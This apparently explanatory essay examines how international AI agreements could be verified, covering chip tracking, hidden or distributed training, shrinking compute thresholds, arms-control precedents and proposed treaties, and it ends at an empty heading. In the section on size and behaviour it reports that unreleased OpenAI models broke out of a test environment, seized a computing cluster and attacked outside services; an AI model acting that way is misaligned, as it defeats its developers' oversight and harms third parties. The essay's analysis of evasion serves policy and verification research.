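The world has about 20.2 million advanced AI chips, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI that Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) use in *How to Catch a GPU*. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Further work could probably trace many of the others, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million to remain unaccounted for. Less is known about where the chips are. Epoch AI has located the buildings that house about 15 per cent of the total, although it was looking only for large ones.

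Satellites can reveal large data centres by their cooling equipment but may miss smaller ones. A data centre with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or chillers that look unusual on a building of its size. In one test, a program searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a supermarket's or a hospital's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that this rests on a single study and that intelligence agencies may do better, but they also think a government might be able to hide a site with even 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

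How much this matters depends on the limit. If developers use 40 per cent of the chips' capacity, as assumed earlier, 10,000 H100s would reach 10^25 FLOP in 29 days, and 1,000 would take under ten months. Satellites alone could not enforce a limit of 10^25 FLOP, but they would do much better with a limit of 10^27, which 10,000 chips would take eight years to reach.

If inspectors track every new chip from the factory, a stock of chips hidden before the agreement starts can't grow afterwards, and it will gradually become outdated. Unusual hiding places don't seem to make much difference. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) conclude in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that a government would find it easier to hide chips on land than under the sea.

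However, Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that untracked chips are dangerous because of their absolute number, even though they are a small share of the total. A million H100s under one government's control could perform 10^27 FLOP in a month. The untracked chips are probably spread among many owners, but each year without a register makes their number harder to determine.

### Training spread over many sites

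Developers can train an AI model on chips in more than one place. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes two ways of doing this. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates several distant data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, many contributors pool their chips over the internet and nobody is in overall control. Both have become easier because newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for a while before combining results with the others, which can cut the traffic between sites by a factor of 500.

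In March 2026, Clark (2026) described one of these projects in *ImportAI 449*. About 20 contributors with eight Nvidia B200 chips each had trained Covenant 72B, a model with 72 billion parameters that would have been respectable in 2023 or 2024. It learned from about 1.1 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the run came to

6 × (72 × 10^9) × (1.1 × 10^12) ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

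Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that decentralized training projects had used about a thousandth of the compute used for the leading models. Their compute was growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the leading models. At those rates, they would need more than five years to catch up. According to the article, they probably could not find enough chips to do so this decade.

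That is reassuring about the most advanced models, but a fixed threshold does not rise as those models use more compute. At 20-fold growth, runs the size of Covenant 72B would grow to almost 10^25 FLOP within a year. An open project that recruits strangers online would be easy to notice, but a government that spread a run across its own small, hidden sites would be much harder to catch.

A training run spread across many sites would still need chips. Kryś and colleagues stress that spreading a run out changes how developers use compute but doesn't reduce the amount they need. It usually requires more. Going from one site to eight reduces performance about as much as losing a third of the compute, and Epoch AI extrapolates that 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as one. Spreading out training would therefore mainly help developers evade a search for large buildings rather than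 the tracking of chips.

Barnett also suggests limiting the total memory of an unmonitored cluster or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, although a competent government might disguise the traffic. The most sceptical view in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* is that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade. That would be most likely if consumer chips became good enough to contribute, because no government could realistically keep a register of them.

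### How a compute threshold goes out of date

Suppose governments ban training runs above 10^26 FLOP because they are worried about what a run of that size can produce today. If developers' efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then after t years the same capability takes

10^26 / g^t FLOP.

If training efficiency improves threefold each year, a common assumption, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP after two years. A training run of that size would be legal.

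Threefold a year now looks too low. Anson Ho, who co-wrote the 2024 paper behind that figure, gives a best guess of tenfold in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, with an 80 per cent chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50. Two other estimates fall outside that range. Gundlach estimates 1.6 in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimates about 60 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

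| Source of the rate | Improvement per year | FLOP needed after two years | H100s needed for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 1× | 10^26 | 32,000 |
| Gundlach | 1.6× | 3.9 × 10^25 | 12,600 |
| Common assumption | 3× | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,600 |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 10^24 | 320 |
| MIRI | 60× | 2.8 × 10^22 | 9 |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Gundlach holds the data and the size of the model fixed, so the figure covers only better algorithms. MIRI looks at the least compute that any developer has needed to reach a given level of performance by any method. The broader measures are more relevant to an agreement, since a developer who cheats could also use better data. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", but even the tenfold rate would seriously weaken monitoring, because a site with 320 chips is much easier to hide from a satellite than one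 with 32,000.

Governments could lower the threshold every year to keep up, but a lower threshold covers far more people, most of them harmless. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of the system to fail as the threshold falls. If the tenfold rate continued, after about four and a half years a single H100 could do the original run in 90 days. At the threefold rate, this would take about nine and a half years. Nobody knows whether either trend can last that long.

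A cap on compute might itself slow the gains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which Gundlach co-wrote, attributes 88 per cent of its measured improvement (on a logarithmic scale) to two changes that both help more in larger training runs. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. Its advantage over an older design was about sixfold in a run of 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold in one 30 times larger. If most progress works like this, developers who stay below a cap would miss some of it. But the experiments went no higher than 10^18 FLOP, and the result depends on extrapolating them to 10^23. Epoch AI also notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data.

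That leaves limits on the research itself. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) include them in their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, though they say they are not happy about it. They worry about sudden jumps in progress as well as the steady trend, since the transformer alone equalled about two years of progress at the threefold rate. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, few enough for inspectors to interview. However, interviews are much weaker evidence than a count of chips, and an important idea may take up only a few pages. A fixed threshold will eventually fail, but one that governments keep lowering might last several years, which could still make it worth having.

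### Gains after the main training run

Developers keep improving a model after its main training run, for example by training it further to solve problems step by step. They can also let it run longer on each question. Epoch AI reports that on some science and mathematics tests, the first models to reason this way did about as well as if they had been trained with ten times as much compute.

An agreement can count the further training, as Scher and colleagues do with a separate, lower limit for work on existing models. Letting models compute for longer is harder to restrict, because running models is what most customers pay for and few governments would want to ban it. Barnett replies that if a model becomes dangerous only when it uses a lot of compute, it may need a large cluster that inspectors are already watching. But the amount of compute needed keeps shrinking. *The Price of Progress*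 (2025) finds that the price of a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of five to ten each year, or 25 to 100 over two years.

Another shortcut is distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's performance and took 3 per cent as much compute to train. A rule that counted only the small model's training run would miss most of the compute behind it.

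Distillation spreads capabilities more than it extends them, because somebody has to train the large model first. If nobody had trained a model above 10^25 FLOP, distillation could help developers match models at that level with less compute, but it would not easily take them further. It is therefore a bigger problem for an agreement that tries to keep existing capabilities from spreading than for one that tries to prevent new ones. Governments could also count the larger model's training compute towards the smaller model's limit, but inspectors would then have to establish where the smaller model's training data came from.

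### Copied and published weights

A leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but it can run on a few. Barnett notes that the weights of the largest openly published models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable disk. Training also normally leaves copies of the weights on many machines. A government that deleted a dangerous model could not prove it to a rival, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

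How much a published model weakens monitoring depends on what makes the model dangerous. Kryś and colleagues point out that people still need large clusters to run a published model at scale. If the danger comes from thousands of copies working together, inspectors can keep monitoring the clusters. If one copy can help one person make a biological weapon, inspectors would have to find every machine able to run it, which is nearly impossible. An agreement that starts after such a model is public would be too late to contain it, but could still prevent the next one.

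### Size, capability and behaviour

Even a perfect record of training compute would not show how capable a model is or how it will behave. GPT-3, from 2020, and gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about the same amount of compute to train, but the newer model does much better on a broad multiple-choice exam. In July 2026, according to the think tank IFP, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services. Inspectors could not have predicted this from the models' training compute.

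Testing the models could reveal some of what monitoring their development would miss, but Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of testing is too immature to verify many of the properties that governments would care about. Confidential computing may eventually let inspectors confirm that they are testing the right model. Even then, a model that fails to solve a problem may still be capable of solving it, because the testers may have asked in the wrong way or users may later find tools that help it succeed. Baker and colleagues add that correctly verifying a score doesn't establish whether the limit on that score was the right one.

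Interpretability research, which tries to work out what the numbers inside a model are doing, might one day settle some of this. Fujimoto and Benz contrast it with nuclear inspection, where trained experts can check a physical measurement against an objective standard. They say interpretability does not yet produce conclusive evidence that AI experts would generally accept. Nobody has a benchmark for identifying dangerous models that is comparable to the neutron readings used under the INF Treaty.

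An agreement that only limits the size of training runs can still work despite this, although it will ban some harmless models and allow some dangerous ones. The problem is much bigger for an agreement that promises safe models, because the parties could not verify the promise. For now, compute is most useful for deciding which models need a closer look.

### How much warning would there be?

Nuclear inspectors often had plenty of time. North Korea's false declaration came to light more than a decade before its first nuclear test. By contrast, a government with 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in three days. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their draft agreement leaves little warning because it lets countries keep their chips. They write that if governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or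 more to rebuild.

AI systems that do AI research could shorten the warning even further. IFP reports that leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect to automate AI research fully by 2028. The effect so far is unclear. Anthropic's measurements suggest that its Mythos models are on a faster trend than earlier ones, while Epoch AI's tests showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. In the most worrying scenario IFP considers, jumps as large as the one Mythos made in cybersecurity would come every week or even every day.

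If governments set the limit at a tenth of the compute they consider dangerous, that safety margin would last a year at the tenfold annual rate. If AI researchers quadrupled the pace, it would last three months, and governments that met once a year to revise the limit would be too late. Barnett adds that AI systems could do this research just by running, without a large training run for inspectors to detect.

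The need for compute may slow AI researchers down. Many ideas work only at large scale, so the researchers would still need chips for experiments, and inspectors can monitor those chips. For this reason, Ho thinks a runaway acceleration is less likely than many people suppose, but still sees a roughly 15 per cent chance of a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency within a year once AI has taken over the research. After a gain like that, one H100 could do in a month what now takes 32,000 of them three months, and no monitoring system based on counting chips would work.

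Barnett argues that governments should act early because they will have no reliable warning before they lose control. On its own, that reasoning could justify restricting almost any technology with unclear dangers. It is more persuasive for the inexpensive steps Barnett recommends first, such as registering chips and keeping their production concentrated. As a last resort, governments could switch off their chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm that they are off. The inspectors would not need to understand what the chips had been doing, but everyone would also lose the chips' permitted uses, and any hidden chips would keep running.

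## Why do states and companies resist inspection?

A government may turn inspectors away because it is cheating or because it wants to protect secrets unrelated to the agreement. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the fear of exposing such secrets is the main obstacle to arms control.

Two rivals in an arms race could often keep the same balance of power for less money by agreeing not to build the weapons. The usual explanation for why they don't, that each fears the other would cheat, is incomplete, because a government could remove its rival's fear by letting in enough inspectors. Something must be stopping governments from doing so.

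### Two rivals who both want a deal

Suppose country B could secretly build missiles, and country A wants to be sure that it doesn't. The numbers here are invented, but the logic is a simplified version of Coe and Vaynman's model. Compared with keeping the agreement, B gains 20 if it cheats successfully and loses 10 if A catches it and the arms race resumes. If p is the chance of detection, cheating does not pay when

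20(1 − p) ≤ 10p,

so p has to be at least two-thirds. A's satellites give it only a 40 per cent chance of detection, so it needs inspectors as well.

The inspectors will also notice where B's defences are weak. Suppose that each extra 10 percentage points of detection gives A knowledge worth 3 if it breaks the agreement and attacks, and that keeping the agreement is worth 12 to A. A then has no reason to attack unless detection rises above 80 per cent. Any amount of access that gives a detection rate between 67 and 80 per cent will suit both countries.

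If each 10 points is worth 6 to A, however, A is tempted to attack once detection passes 60 per cent. B can't safely allow the access that A needs, so the deal fails even though it would have left both better off. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. It disappears if A's satellites improve enough that A no longer needs access. It also disappears if inspectors can learn whether B is complying and nothing else, because B could then allow full access, however tempting it would otherwise be to cheat.

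Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships without any inspections, because spies could see a battleship during the years it took to build. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors. The British Admiralty objected to inspection in 1932 because some of its stocks had "dwindled to a dangerously low level" and Britain's safety depended on keeping this secret. Ministers worried especially that France, which was counting on Britain's promise to defend it, would learn of the weakness.

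Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing UN inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that both concealed weapons work and protected him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

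Coe and Vaynman conclude that Saddam would have let inspectors go anywhere if their visits had not put his security at risk. That goes too far, because Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, and permanent inspectors would have been in the way. But the case is still a warning to anyone writing rules for AI. Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could presume a party guilty if it refuses to cooperate, as in nuclear non-proliferation, but that presumption was wrong in Iraq.

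The INF Treaty shows how the trade-off can ease. The United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. It later asked for access to one missile factory, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. Soviet leaders had also decided that their generals were mostly hiding waste and incompetence.

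This last detail complicates the theory. If inspections can seem dangerous to one set of leaders and merely embarrassing to the next, the trade-off is hard to measure separately from the leaders' willingness to make a deal. Vaynman's later book gives politics a larger role. According to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, it argues that the uncertainty created by unrest or a change of leader can make arms control possible.

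### Silos, fermenters and data centres

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe use two variables to explain why some technologies are harder to inspect than others. One is how easily an outsider can tell military from civil use. If the two look alike, inspectors need to get closer. The other is how deeply the technology is embedded in civil industry and the armed forces, which determines how many unrelated secrets inspectors will come across.

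| Technology | Is military use easy to recognise? | Is the technology in wide use? | What governments have accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile silos | Yes | No | Limits checked by satellite, later with inspectors |
| Warships | Yes | Yes | Limits checked by spies |
| Uranium enrichment | No | No | Intrusive inspections |
| Biotechnology | No | Yes | A ban without inspectors |
| AI data centres | No, although large ones are visible | Yes | Nothing yet |

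Vaynman and Volpe expected AI to be in the same position as biotechnology. They were mainly thinking of military software, which inspectors could identify only by examining the code. Daley puts large data centres somewhere between silos and biotechnology. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or germ weapons, and it fits in an ordinary building. Thousands of AI chips are easier to find than a fermenter, but the same chips may be used by customers and an intelligence agency on the same day.

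The American think tank NIPP (2026) shares Horowitz and Kahn's view that AI is too general-purpose to be treated like a weapon. This is a good argument against limiting AI as a whole, but a weaker one against limiting very large training runs, which need equipment that inspectors can count.

A technology's position in the table can also change. In 1964 the two superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft. A few years later the missiles were in silos and the space rockets were not, so the two were distinguishable by satellite. Governments could try something similar with AI by requiring the largest training runs to happen in buildings used for nothing else. Inspectors would then see fewer unrelated secrets, though companies would lose some freedom to move work between their chips.

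### Three inspections or seven

In the early 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, but seismologists could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. In 1960 the United States proposed 20 on-site inspections a year and the Soviet Union proposed three. The Soviet government withdrew its offer in 1961, complaining that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies", according to TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*.

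At the end of 1962, the Soviet Union returned to its offer of two or three on-site inspections a year, partly through a misunderstanding. Nikita Khrushchev believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had hinted at accepting between two and four. Kennedy wrote back that Dean had mentioned only eight to ten, already far fewer than the 12 to 20 the Americans had wanted before. By February 1963 the Americans had come down to seven.

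According to The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*, the Americans believed that the Soviet Union could conceal underground tests of less than five kilotons. This technical argument does not explain why they wanted seven inspections. Suppose instruments picked up 20 suspicious tremors in a year, and five were secret tests. Three random inspections would have a 60 per cent chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have a 92 per cent chance. If only one tremor was a test, the chances would be 15 and 35 per cent.

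Seismologists could help with such estimates, but they could not say whether 60 per cent was enough, or whether a better chance was worth four more opportunities for espionage. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII* mentions disagreement within the Kennedy administration over how many inspections it needed.

On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections a year. At the same meeting, the American and British envoys said they would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, with no inspections (Office of the Historian's *338. Editorial Note* quotes the American telegram). The two sides agreed on that treaty ten days later and went on testing underground for more than a quarter of a century. They had also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, so a compromise of five inspections a year might not have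 produced a full ban.

Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to show how politicians use technical doubts. A country could muffle a nuclear test by setting off the bomb in a huge underground cavity. Opponents of a test ban assumed this would be fairly easy, while supporters pointed out how hard it would be to dig the cavity in secret. An AI agreement would bring similar arguments about how small a hidden training run inspectors must be able to find, and how quickly. Someone can always think of another way to cheat. Panda and McKeon advise verification designers to avoid worst-case thinking, but sceptics can point to at least one treaty where something close to the worst case happened.

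### A ban on germ weapons without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 does not provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union had opposed on-site inspections. The United States had already renounced its own biological weapons, which it considered of little military use, and did not think inspections were worth holding out for. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

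The Soviet government expanded its biological weapons programme soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, much of it through Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make civilian medicines and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites in 1991. They saw much that worried them, but their hosts insisted that the work was defensive. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme the following year.

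From 1995 to 2001, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, routine visits to laboratories and factories, and investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, saying it would not catch cheats but would put biodefence work and companies' trade secrets at risk. The negotiations then collapsed. Daley notes that members were also arguing about export controls. Weeks after the rejection, the American press revealed that US agencies had secretly built a copy of a Soviet germ bomb and a small production plant made from ordinary commercial equipment. The government said this was defensive research, but an inspector might have found it hard to tell whether it was.

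In biotechnology, the same visit can be both too intrusive and too weak. A visitor could learn a drug company's manufacturing methods and still miss a few flasks of anthrax.

The technology doesn't fully explain the resistance. Chemical plants are also widespread and can also make weapons, yet the Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors. American chemical companies helped work out the procedures, and they had a commercial reason to support the treaty because it restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that haven't joined. Drug companies had no comparable reason to support the biological protocol.

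### How better monitoring of AI could leak more

Daley applies this to a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. Anyone planning a training run above a certain amount of compute would have to declare it in advance and allow monitoring. The agreement would not limit the size of declared runs, because its purpose is to spare each country an unpleasant surprise. AI companies and data-centre operators would keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed. A joint secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories and could request a visit if it found a discrepancy.

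Even dull records would be useful to a spy. The dates of runs could show how often a company experiments, and records of breakdowns could show how reliable a country's chips are. A rival could combine these with electricity use, satellite images and job advertisements to estimate when the next model is due. AI would help with that analysis, as it would with finding an undeclared run.

Daley's central claim is that these problems make each other worse. A country that fears spying hands over less data, which leaves its rival less sure that it is complying. The rival asks for more access, and opponents at home use the remaining doubt to demand a stricter standard. Meeting that standard takes more intrusive monitoring, which increases the fear of spying. Better sensors and analysis can therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

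The argument is plausible, but Daley has no example of the whole cycle in AI, and the Cold War record is mixed. Coe and Vaynman credit spy satellites with making the 1972 missile limits possible. Satellites photograph a country without its permission, so using them to check a treaty exposes little that they would not have captured anyway. The danger comes mainly from monitoring that needs the other side's consent. Yet Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* notes that American and Soviet inspection teams routinely had an intelligence component, which both sides quietly accepted.

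### Proving one thing and hiding the rest

Daley wants any AI agreement to have what the essay calls filterability, meaning that the inspected country can check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on, rather than rely on their promise to ignore everything else. Some methods for this already exist for weapons.

The simplest way to protect secrets during an inspection is managed access, in which hosts let inspectors in but cover anything unrelated to the inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, hosts may shroud equipment and log off computers. In a data centre, inspectors could count chips and trace cables with the screens off. But covers can also hide violations, so hosts need to offer another way to settle doubts, as they did with neutron detectors under New START.

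Another method is a device that reports only yes or no. For a warhead, a detector inside a sealed box could take detailed measurements, compare them with an agreed standard and show a green or a red light. The owner will worry that the box secretly stores the measurements, and the inspectors that it always shows green. One solution is to build several identical boxes and let each side choose some to take apart. This works better for simple electronics than for a modern processor, which is extremely hard to examine. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* adds that the inspecting country might have to reveal how its own sensors work.

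Zero-knowledge proofs go further, because the secret never has to be measured openly. Suppose someone has two cups of marbles and wants to prove that they hold the same number, x, without revealing it. The owner secretly puts 100 − x marbles in each of two buckets. The inspector decides which cup to empty into which bucket, then counts. Both buckets contain 100 marbles, which says nothing about x. If the cups had held different numbers, the owner could have prepared a matching bucket for each, but the inspector would have had a 50 per cent chance of choosing the wrong pairing and exposing the trick. After five rounds with fresh buckets, the chance of catching a cheat is

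1 − (1/2)^5 ≈ 97 per cent.

Physicists have designed a similar test for warheads, using neutron counts in place of marbles. In AI, an operator could use a cryptographic version to prove that a computation stayed within a limit without revealing the code, or let inspectors repeat part of the work in a sealed room. Daley cites recent research that reduced leaks in six small verification tasks, but notes that it does not show a whole system would withstand a hostile government. A proof about a declared computation also would not reveal an undeclared one in another building.

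Coe and Vaynman suggest a neutral inspector who sees everything and reports only whether a country is complying, which would in principle avoid the trade-off. But the UN inspection team in Iraq was supposed to be neutral, and American intelligence reportedly used it anyway.

Baker and colleagues worry that inspection could give others control over AI chips as well as expose secrets. Some of the equipment that checks the chips could also switch them off, so they suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

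### When would a leader accept inspectors?

These methods reduce the drawbacks of inspection, but a leading country still needs a reason to accept it. In Daley's example, advance warning is attractive if neither side is sure that a lead will last and both would find a sudden scramble to catch up very expensive. A country that expects a permanent lead has little to gain from an agreement, even if its rival would gladly sign, because declaring its training runs would mainly help that rival.

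Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want the United States to develop verification technology and also extend its lead over China, partly to gain leverage in negotiations. But a bigger lead would also give Washington less reason to negotiate, and China may doubt that the United States would ever give up an advantage it had worked so hard to increase.

The two governments have accepted only modest measures so far. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that neither measure has any means of verification or enforcement. Each side can decide what to tell the other, so the arrangement exposes very little.

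Companies face a commercial version of the same problem. An AI developer's advantage may depend on a training method that a visiting engineer could remember and describe to a competitor. The developer has more reason to accept inspectors if its competitors must admit them too, or if it would lose customers by refusing, as American manufacturers would have if their country had stayed outside the chemical treaty. But a government that uses a company's models for secret work may keep foreign inspectors out even if the company is willing to let them in. Goldstein describes Anthropic's models as increasingly central to US national security.

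## Which AI agreements have been proposed, and how would they be checked?

As of early December 2026, no government has agreed to limit how powerful its AI systems may become, or to let another government check what its companies are training. Researchers have drafted agreements that would do both. Governments have so far settled for voluntary commitments and statements of principle.

| Arrangement | What it would limit | Who takes part | Who checks | After a breach |
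|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft agreement on superintelligence | Large training runs and some AI research | The United States and China, then nearly everyone | A joint technical body, plus each side's intelligence agencies | Sanctions, loss of chips, finally disruption of the project |
| Uppsala inspectorate | Left open | Members of a future treaty | A new international organisation | Left open |
| Red lines call | The most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI | All governments | Left open | "Robust enforcement", with no details |
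| White House Accord | Nothing directly, but companies promise internal controls | Six American companies | Auditors hired by the companies | No stated penalty |
| Manchester Compact | Still to be negotiated | G20 countries, if they agree | "Independent checks", with no details | Still to be negotiated |
| Trump–Xi understanding | Major military operations launched by AI alone | The United States and China | Nobody | No stated penalty |

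None of these is legally binding. Only the superintelligence draft and the Uppsala plan clearly provide for inspections in other countries, and neither has been put into effect.

### A treaty against superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft agreement in November 2025. In it, Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China stop the development of superintelligence until someone knows how to build it safely, which they think could take decades. People could keep using existing AI models.

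The United States and China would govern the agreement through an Executive Council, which other powers might later join. The researchers estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and that someone else would catch up in a couple of years if both countries paused. They therefore want nearly every country to join, in return for security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

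The draft divides training runs by size:

- Developers could not train anything above 10^24 FLOP.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, they would need approval and would have to accept monitoring.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, they could do as they liked.

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the draft would have made it illegal. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because nobody knows what size of training run becomes dangerous, and they think setting it too high would be worse than setting it too low.

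Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored facility. According to Scher and colleagues, 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. If developers use 40 per cent of the chips' capacity, as assumed earlier, 16 H100s perform

16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second.

One small cluster would reach 10^22 FLOP in 18 days and 10^24 in about five years. Its owner could fairly easily skip the approval process that applies at the lower threshold, but could hardly break the outright ban at the higher one. Sixty such clusters working together could break the ban in a month, or somewhat longer because spreading out a run wastes compute, so inspectors would still have to look for small groups of chips exchanging training data.

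Police and intelligence agencies would first have to find the chips already in use, with the help of supply-chain records, electricity data, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. Inspectors would then have continuous physical access to the chips, at least at first, and would try to tell whether each cluster was training a new model or running an existing one. If engineers later built tamper-resistant controls into the chips, inspectors could visit less often and companies could use the chips for more purposes.

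This goes well beyond what the superpowers accepted for missiles, when the inspectors at Votkinsk had to stay outside the factory gate.

The draft would also ban some research into better algorithms and research that might help people defeat the inspections. Scher and colleagues point to existing restrictions on nuclear and chemical weapons research. The American record of protecting nuclear secrets is not very encouraging. In 1979 the US government obtained a court order to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information. Most of the people who could design such a bomb worked for a few governments, whereas AI researchers work in companies and universities all over the world, and many of them expect to publish.

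Inspectors would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers to detect forbidden research, so they would have less evidence if AI companies automated the work.

A country that broke the rules could face sanctions, visa bans and the loss of chips and chipmaking equipment. As a last resort, the coalition would disrupt the offender's project. These penalties might well work against a small country opposed by both superpowers. They are much weaker if the offender is the United States or China, because the other would have to lead the punishment of a nuclear-armed rival. The draft supports each side's own monitoring of the other, so the compliant side might at least detect a violation in time to restart its own programme. Restarting would protect its position but resume the race that the agreement is meant to prevent.

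### Is the halt worth its costs?

Scher and colleagues acknowledge several drawbacks. The world would go without some useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could expose secrets, and industry and financial markets would lose money. They also concede that the agreement could help authoritarian governments, although they think the current course carries more of that risk. An authority that knew where every sizeable group of chips was and decided which research was legal would be tempting to misuse.

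Whether these drawbacks are acceptable depends mostly on how likely superintelligence is to cause a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would be unacceptable. They cite a 2023 survey of respondents from leading AI conferences, in which 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, once AI outperforms people at everything, and 62 per cent gave a lower figure. Scher and colleagues only sketch their reasons for thinking that developers will fail to make such systems safe, so the draft gives a reader who puts the risk at one in ten thousand little reason to accept the drawbacks.

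The thresholds are also out of date. The researchers believed that the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately. At Anson Ho's tenfold annual rate, the thresholds would already have to be ten times lower to have the same effect. The council could lower them, but it would have more difficulty undoing the year's progress in the models that companies could keep running.

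Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement does not exist. They hope to have a text ready in case that changes, and describe stages by which governments could work up to the full agreement. Daley's hypothetical treaty, under which countries would declare large training runs without limiting them, could be one of those stages. There is some public support for going further. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it.

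### Inspections without an accuser

After a two-day research event in April 2026, Andersson Sundén and colleagues at Uppsala University proposed a new organisation to inspect compliance with an AI treaty. It would resemble the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, and would run a monitoring network somewhat like the one for nuclear tests. They leave open what the treaty should limit and whether governments would sign it.

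The network would continuously collect electricity-grid data, chip export figures, cloud usage patterns, and readings that operators volunteered. Inspectors would routinely visit the most important facilities. They would also visit sites where the data looked unusual and sites that a member government had asked them to inspect.

The most original part of the plan is that a large enough anomaly in computing activity would automatically start an inspection, without anyone having to make an accusation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that challenge inspections for chemical weapons have gone unused partly because violators have powerful allies.

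False alarms could be a serious problem. Suppose that one data centre in 1,000 is breaking the rules, and that the network flags 90 per cent of guilty sites and 1 per cent of innocent ones. The chance that a flagged site is guilty is

(0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.08.

Inspectors would find nothing wrong at about 11 of every 12 sites they visited. This may be tolerable, because an alarm would trigger the visits automatically and a government would have no reason to feel insulted by one. Similarly, neither side had to justify its yearly quota of visits under the INF Treaty. But governments would argue about how sensitive the alarm should be, and those with something to hide would supply some of the data that triggers it. A government could also refuse to admit inspectors, and the Uppsala plan has no penalty for that.

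The organisation would struggle to hire inspectors. International inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Paying 100 inspectors $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year, which is not much for governments worried about a catastrophe. It would be harder to keep inspectors from moving to the companies they had inspected and taking what they had learned with them. The OPCW already loses expertise because it limits employment to seven years, and a similar rule for AI inspectors would make such moves routine.

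### Red lines by the end of 2026

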